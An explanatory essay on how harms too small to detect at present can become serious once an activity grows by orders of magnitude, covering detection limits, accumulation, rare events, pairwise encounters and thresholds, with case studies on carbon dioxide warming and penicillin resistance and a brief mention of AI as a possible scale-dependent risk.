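# Detecting harms that appear only after a quantity grows by several orders of magnitude

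## How a harm can be absent at one scale and serious at another

A scale-dependent harm is too small or too rare to observe at an activity's present size, but serious at a much larger size. The growth in question is usually several orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. The standard examples are carbon dioxide, antibiotic resistance, damage to the ozone layer and debris in orbit. In each case, somebody argued early on that a seemingly harmless activity would become harmful if it kept growing. The same could be true of AI, as developers train larger models, people use them more often, and more of them act on one another.

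An activity with no record of harm may be safe, or it may still be too small to cause harm. Waiting to find out can be risky if the damage is slow to reverse. But anyone can imagine damage from almost any activity at a million times its present size, so the possibility alone is a poor reason to act. An analyst needs some account of how the harm would grow. Five patterns describe most cases, and they often occur together.

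### The detection limit

The detection limit is the smallest effect that the available measurements can tell apart from natural variation or chance. Chemists have an exact version. They take repeated readings of a "blank", a sample that contains none of the substance, and the readings scatter around a mean. In IUPAC's entry *limit of detection* (IUPAC is the international union that standardises chemical terms), the smallest reading that counts as a detection is

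x = mean of the blanks + k × standard deviation of the blanks

The standard deviation measures the scatter, and analysts choose k based on how much confidence they need. If the blanks average 2.0 units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and k is 3, the limit is 3.5. A sample that adds 1 unit will usually fall below that limit and be mistaken for a blank.

Better instruments lower the detection limit, and so does taking more readings. Averaging n independent readings reduces the scatter by a factor of the square root of n, so detecting an effect a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many readings. In climate science, the *Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses the field, describes a signal as emerging when it exceeds the size of natural variations, for example when the ratio of signal to noise passes 1 or 2. It also distinguishes detecting a change, which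 means showing that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, from identifying its cause. A scientist may understand a cause well and still be unable to detect its effect.

### An effect proportional to the quantity

In the simplest pattern the harm per unit never changes:

effect = b × Q

where Q is the size of the activity and b is the effect of one unit. Take the blanks above and let each unit of activity add 0.01 to the reading. At Q = 10 the activity adds 0.1, which disappears in a scatter of 0.5. It reaches the detection limit at Q = 150. At Q = 1,000 it adds 10, five times the natural background, although nothing about the process has changed along the way.

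Outside the laboratory the background wanders from month to month, and the analyst has to find a slow trend inside it. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, use a formula that Tiao and colleagues established in 1990. It gives the number of years of monthly data needed for a 90 per cent chance of finding a steady trend:

years = [3.3 × (σ/ω) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

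Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ω is the trend per year, and φ is the autocorrelation, meaning how strongly one month's deviation carries over into the next. With noise of 10 per cent and no carry-over, a trend of 5 per cent per decade takes 16.3 years to detect. A trend of 1 per cent per decade takes 47.8 years, so a real and steady effect can go undetected for decades. If φ is 0.5, the 5 per cent trend takes 23.4 years instead of 16.3, and an analyst who ignores the carry-over will be too confident in an early result. A sudden jump in the record, for example from a change of instrument, may lengthen the wait by half or more.

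### Accumulation

Some activities leave something behind. The stock is the amount that has accumulated, as opposed to the amount added each year, and the lifetime is the average time that a unit of the stock persists before something removes it. With M for the stock, E for yearly emissions and τ for the lifetime,

dM/dt = E − M/τ

The left side is the rate at which the stock changes. It equals what comes in minus what goes out, and the outflow is larger when there is more to remove. Lecture notes on atmospheric chemistry from the University of Washington give the solution, which for a stock that starts at zero under constant emissions is

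M(t) = E × τ × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

Suppose emissions are 1 unit a year and the lifetime is 100 years. The stock reaches 9.5 units after ten years, 39 after fifty, 63 after a hundred and 86 after two hundred, approaching a ceiling of 100. Someone who tracks only yearly emissions sees no growth, even though the stock, which does the damage, keeps growing for generations.

The equation also shows why a late response works slowly. If everyone halves emissions in year fifty, the ceiling falls to 50, but the stock is only at 39, so it keeps rising. If emissions stop altogether, the stock declines with the same lifetime that governed its build-up, and more than a third of it is still there a century later. A substance with a lifetime of about a week (0.02 years), emitted at the same rate, has a ceiling of 0.02 units, five thousand times lower, and reaches it within a couple of months. The lifetime is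 therefore worth knowing before almost anything else about a substance that might accumulate. Real stocks may have several removal processes with different lifetimes, in which case the single τ is a simplification.

### A rare event and very many trials

If an event has probability p on each trial, then over N independent trials

expected events = p × N
chance of at least one event = 1 − (1 − p)^N

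Suppose a harmful event has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use. A tester who runs 1,000 trials has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing it, but a billion uses will produce about a thousand such events.

The tester's real problem is that p is unknown and the count so far is zero. The "rule of three" turns that zero into a bound. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained it to surgeons, who had begun to report series of keyhole operations without a single death. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of such a run satisfies

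(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and for n above about 30 the answer is very nearly p = 3/n. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) Eypasch applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the clean record was compatible with a true rate anywhere up to 4 in 1,000 operations, or up to 12 in 100.

A thousand clean tests therefore leave a 95 per cent upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the rate of harm. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3 million harmful events. Lowering the bound to one expected event in a billion uses would require about 3 billion clean tests, three times the number of uses. The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble later use. A thousand tests that are near copies of one another provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones.

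The 3 million is a worst case, though, and is easy to misuse. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when analysts use them as estimates in further calculations. No neutral estimate is available to replace the bound. Laplace's rule, which treats every rate as equally likely before any data are collected, gives 1/(n + 2), or about a million events in the billion uses. Another standard starting assumption, Jeffreys's, gives half that, and the true number may be zero. The paper advises using everything known about the event, which in practice means knowing something about what would cause it.

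### Encounters between pairs

Where harm comes from two things meeting, the count that matters is the number of possible pairs. Among N units that is

pairs = N × (N − 1)/2

which for large N is close to half of N squared. A hundred units form 4,950 pairs. Ten thousand units form just under 50 million. If each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful encounter in a year, the hundred units can expect one encounter in about two hundred years, and the ten thousand can expect fifty every year. The number of units grew a hundredfold and the harm ten-thousandfold. The risk to each single unit also rose, by a factor of about a hundred, even though no unit became any more dangerous.

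The square law holds only where every unit can meet every other, so any claim based on it depends on which units can meet. If each of the ten thousand units only ever meets ten partners, there are 50,000 pairs, and the expected rate drops to one encounter in twenty years. Where the law does hold, and a stock of long-lived objects grows in proportion to time, the encounters among them grow with the square of time.

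### A threshold

A threshold is a value of the growing quantity beyond which the system behaves differently in kind. One important sort arises where a harmful event can set off others. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further events that one event causes. Suppose it rises with the size of the activity, perhaps because each event reaches more neighbours as they crowd together, so that R = Q/100. While R is below 1, every chain of events dies out. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections*, which treats the case of new diseases, gives the average length of such a chain, counting the event that began it:

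average chain = 1/(1 − R)

At Q = 10 a chain averages 1.1 events, at Q = 50 it averages 2, and at Q = 90 it averages 10. At Q = 110, R is 1.1 and the formula no longer applies. Each round is on average a tenth larger than the one before, so one initial event leads to an average of nearly 14,000 events in the hundredth round alone, unless the chain runs out of things to affect. Raising Q by about a fifth, from 90 to 110, is enough to turn a tolerable nuisance into runaway growth, which feeds itself and continues after the original cause has stopped.

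When a system crosses the threshold, the change may go unnoticed for quite a while, because a chain above the threshold can still die out by luck. In the model that *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* uses, the probability that the chains from n separate starting events all die out is 1/R^n. At R = 1.1, about nine in ten single starts die out, and ten starts all die out 39 per cent of the time.

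An average R can also hide a group that has crossed the threshold of 1. Parag, Santillana and colleagues (2026) point out in *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* that infinitely many combinations of growing and shrinking groups produce an overall R of exactly 1. For example, if two groups have 100 cases each, one with R = 0.5 and the other with R = 1.5, the total is still 200 after one round of infection and looks stable. After five rounds it is over 760, with nearly all the cases in the second group. Using the highest group R instead of the average solves this problem, but Parag and colleagues found that it also raises frequent alarms over random fluctuations.

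### Why a curve through present data is not enough

Extending a line through existing data without understanding what causes the harm can give a badly wrong estimate at larger scales, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short range. Suppose a harm grows with the square of a quantity, and the data cover only 10 per cent either side of today's level. A straight line fits those data to within about 1 per cent of today's harm. At a hundred times today's level, the harm would be 10,000 times today's, but the line predicts only 199 times.

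Accumulation causes a similar problem. Ten years of constant emissions at 1 unit a year give a stock of 9.5 units if the lifetime is a century and 9.95 if it is a millennium. Few measurements could distinguish the two, yet the levels at which the stocks eventually stop growing differ tenfold. The fit fails worst close to a threshold. As R goes from 0.01 to 0.02, the average chain goes from 1.010 to 1.020 events. Extending the line through those points to R = 1 gives a chain of about two events, but the true average there has no limit. Even a visible upward curve may do little to show which model is right. *Estimation of reproduction numbers in real time* notes that many epidemic models produce exponential growth as long as the supply of uninfected people is not yet running down. For a rare event that has never happened, there is no curve to fit.

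A record spanning several orders of magnitude could distinguish many of these curves, but no such record exists for a harm below the detection limit. A mechanism, meaning the chain of causes by which the quantity produces the harm, can take its place. It gives the shape of the curve and breaks the harm into parts that someone can measure now. A chemist can estimate how long a substance lasts from the reactions that destroy it, long before the stock does any damage. An engineer can work out which units can meet. The mechanism may also show where the curve must bend because a supply runs out or another process takes over. It can be wrong, or it can be right but incomplete because nobody has thought of an offsetting process. Its advantage over the fitted line is that its parts can be tested and found wrong while the activity is still small.

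### The choice of cases

The four standard examples are useful because each has an early argument on record that we can compare with later observations. But they are famous because the danger turned out to be real, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose analysts issue a hundred equally plausible warnings and ten prove right, a rate of 10%. If historians record nine of the ten correct warnings but only two of the ninety wrong ones, about 82% of the recorded warnings will have been right.

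The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only cases in which a sound warning was ignored. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For a later volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged examples in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* and confirmed four, including the American swine flu campaign of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. They concluded that fear of needless precaution is misplaced.

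However, four out of 88 is not the failure rate of warnings, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. This left out alarms that no regulator acted on, and about a third of the 88 went into a category for which "the jury is still out". For judging predictions, it is better to count any warning, whether or not it led to regulation, as a false alarm if the harm would not have occurred even without a response.

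A search that starts from what people remember has much the same weakness, because it is likely to miss warnings that failed without attracting notice. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for efforts to prevent a severe problem decades in advance and with little feedback in its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020). The group collected leads from the web, colleagues and a bounty, and spent about half an hour on each of some twenty cases. It found no clear examples, though six cases seemed worth a closer look.

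Scientists revised or withdrew their warnings about supersonic airliners and aerosol cooling, but including these cases only partly corrects the bias in the sample, because they are well known too. A set of cases like this can show how a sound inference was put together and which parts of it went wrong, but not how likely the next warning is to be right.

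## Carbon dioxide: a sound calculation with the wrong timetable

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, trying to explain the ice ages, calculated how much the Earth would warm or cool if the air held more or less carbon dioxide. Industry was then burning about 500 million tons of coal a year, far too little for anyone to see an effect on temperature. His account of the physics has held up fairly well, but the expectation that the gas would take thousands of years to build up proved wrong. For half a century, most experts doubted that it would build up, or matter, at all.

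### Absorption measured by moonlight

Sunlight passes through the air with little loss. The warmed ground gives the heat back as infrared radiation, and water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb much of it. To calculate the effect on temperature, Arrhenius had to know how strongly the two gases, in the amounts found in the atmosphere, absorb radiation from a body at about 15 °C. Nobody had done the experiment, and he could not afford the apparatus.

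In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), Arrhenius used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of heat from the full moon. When the moon is low, its radiation crosses more air and therefore more carbon dioxide. The humidity that night gives the amount of water vapour. Langley had split the radiation into 21 bands with a rock-salt prism, and Arrhenius estimated the fraction of each band that passes through one unit of each gas, with one unit of carbon dioxide being the amount in a vertical column of the atmosphere. In one band, a unit of carbon dioxide let through 93.4 per cent of the radiation and a unit of water vapour 77.5 per cent.

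The data were poor, but there were no others. Readings from some months averaged more than twice those from others, and Arrhenius rescaled them to agree. A low moon also puts more carbon dioxide and water vapour in the path at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, and he conceded that he might have attributed some of the vapour's absorption to carbon dioxide. The observations covered only about 1.1 to 2.25 units of carbon dioxide, so his results for a doubling or more were extrapolations, and he thought them probably a little high. Crawford (1997) points out in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* that Langley had warned that his own work gave "no conclusion which we are absolutely sure of".

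### From absorption to temperature

A simplified version of the energy balance treats the air as a single layer that absorbs a fraction β of the ground's radiation. The layer warms until it gives off as much heat as it takes in, half of it upwards and half back down. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature T. If A is the sunlight that the ground absorbs and γ is the radiation constant, the ground's budget is

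γT⁴ = A + (β/2) × γT⁴

which rearranges to

γT⁴ = 2A/(2 − β)

More absorption raises β, which shrinks the denominator and warms the ground. Arrhenius's full equation also accounts for sunlight absorbed in the air, reflection from the surface, and heat that winds and currents bring in, but β enters it in the same way for bare land. He found that ground at 0 °C with a β of 0.70 warms by 5.6 °C if β rises to 0.80, and by 11.7 °C if β rises to 0.90.

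Arrhenius assumed that relative humidity stays constant as the air warms, meaning that the air keeps the same percentage of the vapour it could hold. Warmer air can hold more, so it gains water vapour, which absorbs more heat and warms the ground further. To account for this feedback, he calculated the warming, adjusted the vapour, and recalculated the warming until the answer settled.

According to his tables, β is about 0.79 for air of average composition. Doubling the carbon dioxide with the vapour unchanged raises β to 0.86, which warms the ground by about 4.5 °C. The vapour in the air then increases by roughly 40 per cent, which raises β to 0.88 and the total warming to about 5.6 °C.

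Arrhenius repeated this for every ten degrees of latitude and all four seasons, using about 780 humidity measurements and correcting for clouds and oceans. He calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause warming ranging from 4.95 °C near the equator to 6.05 °C in the far north. The area-weighted average was about 5.4 °C for the part of the globe he covered. At 2.5 to 3 times the existing level, he estimated that the Arctic would warm by about 8 to 9 °C, enough to account for the fossils of warm-climate plants found there. He left melting snow out of the table, although he expected it to strengthen the effect near the poles.

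He also noticed a regularity. Each multiplication of the gas by the same factor adds about the same number of degrees, or in modern notation

warming = S × log₂(C/C₀)

where C/C₀ is the new concentration divided by the old and S is the warming for one doubling. The curve therefore bends downwards, unlike most of those in the previous section. The first 100 parts per million matter more than the next 100, and a straight line through early data would overstate the later warming if the gas grew steadily.

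### Coal and the calendar

The 1896 paper doesn't forecast when carbon dioxide would double. It reproduces an estimate by Arrhenius's colleague, the geologist Arvid Högbom, that burning a year's coal added carbon dioxide equal to about a thousandth of what was already in the air. Högbom thought the weathering of rocks removed about as much, and he described the industrial source as temporary. Both men used coal mainly as a comparison, to show that the natural flows of carbon were large enough to have changed the climate in the past.

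Arrhenius estimated a date in a popular lecture that year. He reckoned that the sea would absorb five-sixths of the carbon dioxide that industry released. Crawford reports periods of 500 and 3,000 years from the lecture, but assigns the longer one to a world without oceans. That must be the wrong way round, because an ocean that absorbs the gas slows its build-up in the air. If industry released a thousandth of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide each year, the amount in the air would rise by half in 500 years without an ocean and in 3,000 years with one. A rise of half also fits the warming of 3 to 4 °C that he mentioned, which his table gives for 1.5 times the gas.

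That arithmetic assumes coal burning stays constant. In his popular book *Worlds in the Making*, Arrhenius (1908) reported that world coal use had grown from 510 million tons in 1890 to 550 in 1894, 690 in 1899 and 890 in 1904. Coal now added a seven-hundredth of the air's carbon dioxide each year, and he wrote that the increase would speed up if consumption kept growing. He now expected industry to change the air noticeably within "a few centuries", and he had lowered his estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to 4 °C.

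His own coal figures showed that consumption had grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1890, but he did not work out what that growth implied. If five-sixths of the emitted gas went into the sea, atmospheric carbon dioxide would take 4,200 years to double at the constant 1904 rate of consumption, but only about 130 years if consumption kept growing at 4 per cent. Both results use the same physics and differ only in the assumed growth of consumption, so a better measurement of absorption would not have helped anyone choose between them.

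Arrhenius also did not think of the warming as a harm. *Worlds in the Making* looks forward to "more equable and better climates", especially in cold regions, and to larger harvests for a growing population. His calculation covered only temperature, not what a change of several degrees would do to coasts, farming or ecosystems, so even a reader who accepted every number had little reason to see a warning in it.

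### The claim that absorption was already saturated

Knut Ångström, a physicist at Uppsala, published an objection in 1900 that many found decisive. An assistant had passed infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. When the assistant removed a third of the gas, the amount of radiation getting through scarcely changed. The gas already seemed to absorb almost all the radiation it could at the wavelengths it affects, and water vapour absorbed some of the same wavelengths. If so, adding carbon dioxide to the air would barely increase the amount of radiation the air absorbed.

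In the single-layer model above, he would have had a point. Once β reaches 1 the layer absorbs everything, γT⁴ equals 2A, and more gas makes no difference. But a tube on a bench is a poor model of an atmosphere that gets colder and thinner with height. Suppose the air is opaque enough to make up n layers, each of which absorbs everything that reaches it from the layers next to it. The same bookkeeping then gives

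γT⁴ = (n + 1) × A

and the ground keeps warming as n grows. What matters is how high radiation must travel before the remaining air is thin enough to let it escape to space. More carbon dioxide raises that level. The air up there is colder and radiates less, so the planet loses less heat than it receives and warms until the two balance again. The lower atmosphere cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre, so raising the escape level by 150 metres requires about 1 °C of warming below, before any feedback.

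Overlap with water vapour matters much less at those heights, because cold air holds very little vapour. Carbon dioxide also absorbs only partially at the edges of its main band of wavelengths, even when the centre is opaque. Each doubling of the gas widens the opaque part by about the same amount, which is the main reason Arrhenius's rule is logarithmic.

The 1896 paper already contained the main idea of this reply. Arrhenius estimated that the air absorbs 40 per cent of the ground's radiation within about 233 metres. He also estimated that much of the radiation escaping to space comes from around 15,000 metres, where carbon dioxide does most of the absorbing and the air is about 42 °C colder. He worked out a correction for the difference, found that it changed his average result by only about 2 per cent, and went back to the simpler formula. His 1901 answer to Ångström persuaded few people.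 The matter was not really settled until the 1950s, when the physicist Gilbert Plass used an early computer to add up the radiation layer by layer with much better absorption data.

Ångström's measurement was broadly right, and the criticism of Langley's data was fair. The mistake was to assume that absorption along one path through a tube determines how much heat the planet loses. This made the experiment look like a refutation for a long time.

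### The ocean as a limitless store

The second objection was that the gas would never accumulate in the air. The sea holds about fifty times as much carbon as the air, and many experts assumed that the sea would absorb nearly all the carbon dioxide industry released.

The oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess tested this in a 1957 paper on the exchange of carbon dioxide between the atmosphere and the ocean. The radioactive carbon in coal and oil decayed long ago, so burning them dilutes the radioactive carbon in the air. Revelle and Suess used the size of that dilution and related measurements to estimate that a molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the air for about ten years before it dissolves in the sea.

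Ten years is how long a single molecule stays in the air before one from the water replaces it. If the extra carbon dioxide also lasted only ten years, the stock equation of the previous section would limit it to about ten years' worth of emissions, which would support the objection. The excess lasts far longer because surface seawater can take up only a small net amount of carbon. Dissolved carbon dioxide reacts with carbonate, which is in limited supply near the surface, so when the gas in the air rises by 10 per cent, the carbon in the surface water rises by only about 1 per cent.

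The air and the surface water hold roughly equal amounts of carbon. If each held 100 units and industry added 11, about 10 would stay in the air and 1 would go into the surface water. The deep ocean has room for much more, but surface water takes centuries to mix into it.

Revelle and Suess mentioned this resistance but drew a cautious conclusion. They still believed that the sea had absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from past burning, and they called the increase in the air small so far. They wrote that it might become significant in coming decades if fuel burning kept rising exponentially. Their paper reopened the question, but settling it required measuring carbon dioxide in the air.

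### Callendar's thermometers and Keeling's gas analyser

Guy Callendar, a British steam engineer, had already claimed in 1938 that both carbon dioxide and temperature were rising. He estimated that burning fuel had released about 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide in the previous half century and that three-quarters of it had stayed in the air. By his calculation, this should have warmed the world by 0.003 °C a year. He collected records from 200 weather stations and found that temperatures had risen by about 0.005 °C a year, or a quarter of a degree in fifty years.

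Callendar's comparison was weaker than it looks, because the old measurements of carbon dioxide varied with place and method by more than the increase he was looking for. The observed warming was also larger than his theory predicted, so something else was probably contributing and might have caused all of it. He had good evidence of warming but much weaker evidence of its cause. The Northern Hemisphere cooled between about 1940 and 1970, which made his conclusion harder to accept.

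In 1958 Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide with an infrared analyser at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, far from cities and forests, and he had others made in Antarctica. The concentration at Mauna Loa rose and fell by about 6 parts per million each year as northern plants grew and decayed. It also climbed by around 1 part per million from one year to the next, and by 1960 he could report the rise. He had lowered the detection limit, defined in the previous section, by using a more precise instrument and a site free of most of the local variation that had obscured any trend in earlier samples.

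A record of the gas could show that the ocean was not absorbing everything. It could not show that the climate was responding.

### Forecasting when the warming would show

By the late 1970s several groups' models predicted warming, but the temperature record did not clearly show it. In *Climate impact of increasing atmospheric carbon dioxide*, Hansen, Johnson and colleagues (1981) asked when the warming should become detectable. They calculated the warming expected from carbon dioxide year by year and compared it with the natural variation in the temperature record. Warming larger than one standard deviation of that variation would be suggestive, and warming larger than two would be hard to attribute to chance.

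By then temperatures had risen 0.4 °C in a century, which was consistent with the theory but still within the range of natural variation. Hansen and colleagues concluded that the carbon dioxide warming should exceed natural variation by the end of the century, and that the 1980s would very probably be warm. This forecast made the theory testable, because if no clear warming had appeared by 2000, supporters could no longer have said that the effect was too small to see.

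The date turned out about right. *On human fingerprints of climate change*, a 2025 conference talk by Santer, Solomon and colleagues, compares the wording of successive IPCC assessments. In its first assessment, in 1990, the IPCC considered unequivocal detection unlikely "for a decade or more". In its second, in 1995, it found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence", and in its fifth, in 2013, it concluded that people were extremely likely to have been the dominant cause of the warming since the mid-twentieth century.

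The date of detection also depends on what one measures. Rainfall varies so much that *Detecting the Climatic Effects of Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, a report from the 1980s, predicted that natural fluctuations would hide any change in it even across whole continents. Change is much easier to detect in the upper atmosphere. In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald had predicted that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, the layer from about 15 to 50 kilometres up. Carbon dioxide in the stratosphere radiates heat to space, and adding more lets the layer lose heat more efficiently. A brighter sun would tend to warm both layers, so warming below combined with cooling above points to carbon dioxide rather than the sun as the cause.

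In *Human influence on climate detectable in the late 19th century*, Santer, Solomon and colleagues (2025) estimated how early scientists could have detected human-caused climate change if they had had accurate instruments for the whole atmosphere in 1860. They took the pattern of human-caused change from climate models and looked for the year in which its strength would clearly exceed natural variation. For the middle and upper stratosphere, that year was about 1885. With measurements from only the northern mid-latitudes, it was 1894.

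*A Thought Experiment Reveals the Fingerprints of Climate Change Came Early*, the team's own account in Scientific American, reports that carbon dioxide rose by only about 10 parts per million between 1860 and 1899, compared with roughly 54 between 2000 and 2024. The earlier rise was enough to leave a detectable fingerprint in simulations of the upper stratosphere, because natural variation there is small and has a different pattern. In the same simulations, the warming of the lower atmosphere, where people live, emerges only after 1950. *Modeled and Observed Stratospheric Temperature Changes* (Santer, Solomon and colleagues, 2026) confirms the fingerprint in satellite observations with high confidence and rejects a contrary claim by the US Department of Energy.

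The 1885 date is a best case, because it assumes instruments that did not yet exist and models that researchers later used to choose which layer and pattern to look for. Arrhenius had no reason to look 40 kilometres up. Still, the choice of measurement hid the effect for more than half a century after it had become large enough to find. Understanding a mechanism can show researchers where the signal is strong and the noise weak, long before the harm is visible.

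### Scoring the projections

A projection of warming can be inaccurate because the model responds wrongly to a given amount of gas or because the modeller gives it the wrong amount. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues separated these two errors in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020). They searched the literature for papers that gave both a future temperature and a future carbon dioxide level, and added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Selecting papers by their contents rather than by how well they were remembered avoids some of the bias described in the previous section.

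The first test compared projected and observed warming over time, up to 2017 or the end of the projection. The second divided warming by forcing, which is the change in the planet's heat balance due to greenhouse gases and other causes:

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature)/(change in forcing)

Forcing is measured in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The result is in degrees of warming per doubling, which should not depend on whether the modeller guessed emissions correctly. Of the 17 projections, 10 were consistent with observations on the first test and 14 on the second.

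Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score below 0 means the projection did worse than assuming no change. The table gives the median scores for five projections: one by the climatologist J. Murray Mitchell in 1970, one from Hansen's 1981 paper, two from a 1988 paper by Hansen's group, and the one in the first IPCC report.

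| Projection | Warming over time | Warming for a given forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen 1981, scenario 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| First IPCC report, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Scenario B, which Hansen's group had called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated the warming by about 54 per cent, and critics have often cited it as a failure. Its forcing grew 27 per cent too fast, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, the family of gases that includes CFCs. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to a given forcing was about a fifth too strong, an error within the uncertainty of the observations.

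Mitchell's projection, by contrast, got the temperature about right because two errors partly cancelled. Hausfather and colleagues note that several models of the 1970s assumed the atmosphere would respond at once, ignoring the heat that goes into the deep ocean, and so warmed too much for a given forcing. These models also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. A NASA history of Hansen's work describes his group's surprise at finding that those other gases together had an effect comparable to that of carbon dioxide. An analyst who checked only the temperature would have overrated Mitchell's model and underrated Hansen's 1988 model.

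The correction assumes that warming is proportional to forcing, which isn't true when forcing changes abruptly or stops changing. Scenario C of the 1988 paper, which held forcing roughly constant after 2000, failed the second test, although scenarios A and B from the same model passed. The 1971 paper better known for forecasting cooling by aerosols had the lowest score for warming over time, 0.19. Its model responded too weakly to carbon dioxide.

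Arrhenius estimated in 1896 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 5.4 °C of warming, and in 1908 he put the figure at 4 °C. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C, so his first figure was nearly twice the best estimate and his second is at the top of the range. The World Meteorological Organization reported in 2025 that carbon dioxide averaged 423.9 parts per million in 2024, about 52 per cent above the pre-industrial level, and that the year was about 1.55 °C warmer than the average for 1850 to 1900. Arrhenius's table gives 3.1 to 3.7 °C for that increase in carbon dioxide, but this is the warming after the climate has fully adjusted, and the oceans are still warming in response.

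Arrhenius's timetable was much less accurate. Högbom had put the gas at about 300 parts per million. If fuel burning had added a thousandth of that each year and the sea had absorbed five-sixths of the addition, the concentration would have risen by about 2 per cent between 1896 and 2024. It actually rose by about 41 per cent, some twenty times as much, because fuel burning grew enormously and the sea absorbed far less than that share.

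## Antibiotic resistance: an early warning that missed how resistance spreads

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 and warned in 1945 that careless use would breed bacteria it could not kill. American factories were then making an estimated 270 pounds of it a month. Landecker (2015) reports in *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* that American production of all antibiotics had reached roughly 50 million pounds a year by the 2000s, some fifteen thousand times as much. Unlike Arrhenius, who had not allowed for the growth of coal burning, Fleming expected supply to grow, and thought the world would have enough penicillin within a year. But he and most bacteriologists of the time did not realise that bacteria can pass resistance to their neighbours, even those of other species. They thought a resistant bacterium could pass the trait only to its own descendants.

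### What was known by 1945

Scientists knew that bacteria could resist penicillin before it became a medicine. In 1940 the Oxford biochemists Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain reported that some bacteria make an enzyme that destroys penicillin. Doctors treated the first patients the following year, and in 1942 researchers running early trials found resistant infections with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infected wounds and blood poisoning. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, a case study for AI Impacts, notes that by 1942 scientists had also produced resistance in the laboratory by repeatedly exposing staphylococci to penicillin.

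The likely explanation was natural selection. A large population of bacteria includes a few cells that happen to withstand the drug, and once the drug kills the others, those few multiply and replace them. An experiment published in 1945 supported this account by finding that staphylococcal populations with more genetic variety became resistant faster.

Fleming ended his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), with a warning about doses that are too small: "If you use penicillin, use enough." He said that microbes in the laboratory readily became resistant when exposed to too little penicillin to kill them, and that the same thing had "occasionally happened in the body". He illustrated the warning with a story set in a time when anyone could buy penicillin in a shop. A Mr X treats his sore throat with too little of it, breeds resistant streptococci and infects his wife, who gets pneumonia and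 dies because penicillin no longer works.

### Which parts of the forecast held

The forecast assumed that people would be able to take penicillin by mouth, that they would dose themselves badly, and that low doses would select for resistant bacteria. Fleming was right about the oral form. Doctors in 1945 mostly gave penicillin by injection in hospital, but several groups were working on alternatives, and an oral version went on sale in 1951.

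The warning about self-dosing is harder to assess, because governments acted on it. In 1947 the British government asked Fleming and other experts whether it should control sales of penicillin. They all agreed that unrestricted sale would be a grave danger to public health, since small quantities taken over a long period could make bacteria resistant. Parliament passed the controls, although one member objected that it was "a novel step" to restrict a drug that was neither poisonous nor dangerous.

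Resistance was already rising in hospitals by then. Fewer than 1 per cent of hospital strains of *S. aureus* were resistant when doctors began using penicillin. Afroze, Faisal and colleagues (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Review of Antibiotics and Antimicrobial Resistance in the Aquaculture Sector* that the share reached 14 per cent in 1946 and 38 per cent in 1947, and is now above 90 per cent. Between 1946 and 1947 the ratio of resistant to susceptible strains almost quadrupled. At that pace, the share would go from 1 per cent to 38 per cent in about three years. The start would also have been easy to miss, because a hospital that tested 50 strains when 1 per cent were resistant had a 60 per cent chance of finding no resistant ones.

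Almost none of this resistance can have come from patients like Mr X, because it arose before anyone could buy penicillin tablets. A physician had written in 1944 that penicillin was so awkward to administer that "there does not seem to be the same danger" of resistance as with the sulfonamides, older drugs that patients could take on their own. Fleming and this physician disagreed about whether self-treatment was coming, but both thought it was the main source of danger. Resistant strains stayed rare outside hospitals for some years, though Stewart found no study that measured them there before 1957. By the late 1960s they caused more than 80 per cent of *S. aureus* infections both inside and outside hospitals.

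Low doses select resistant bacteria, as Fleming said, but so do proper doses. A full course of treatment acts on all the bacteria a patient carries, including the harmless ones in the gut and on the skin, and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. Landecker quotes the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as saying that "simply using antibiotics creates resistance". Telling patients to use enough therefore addresses the resistance caused by low doses but not the main route to resistance, which is use at proper doses.

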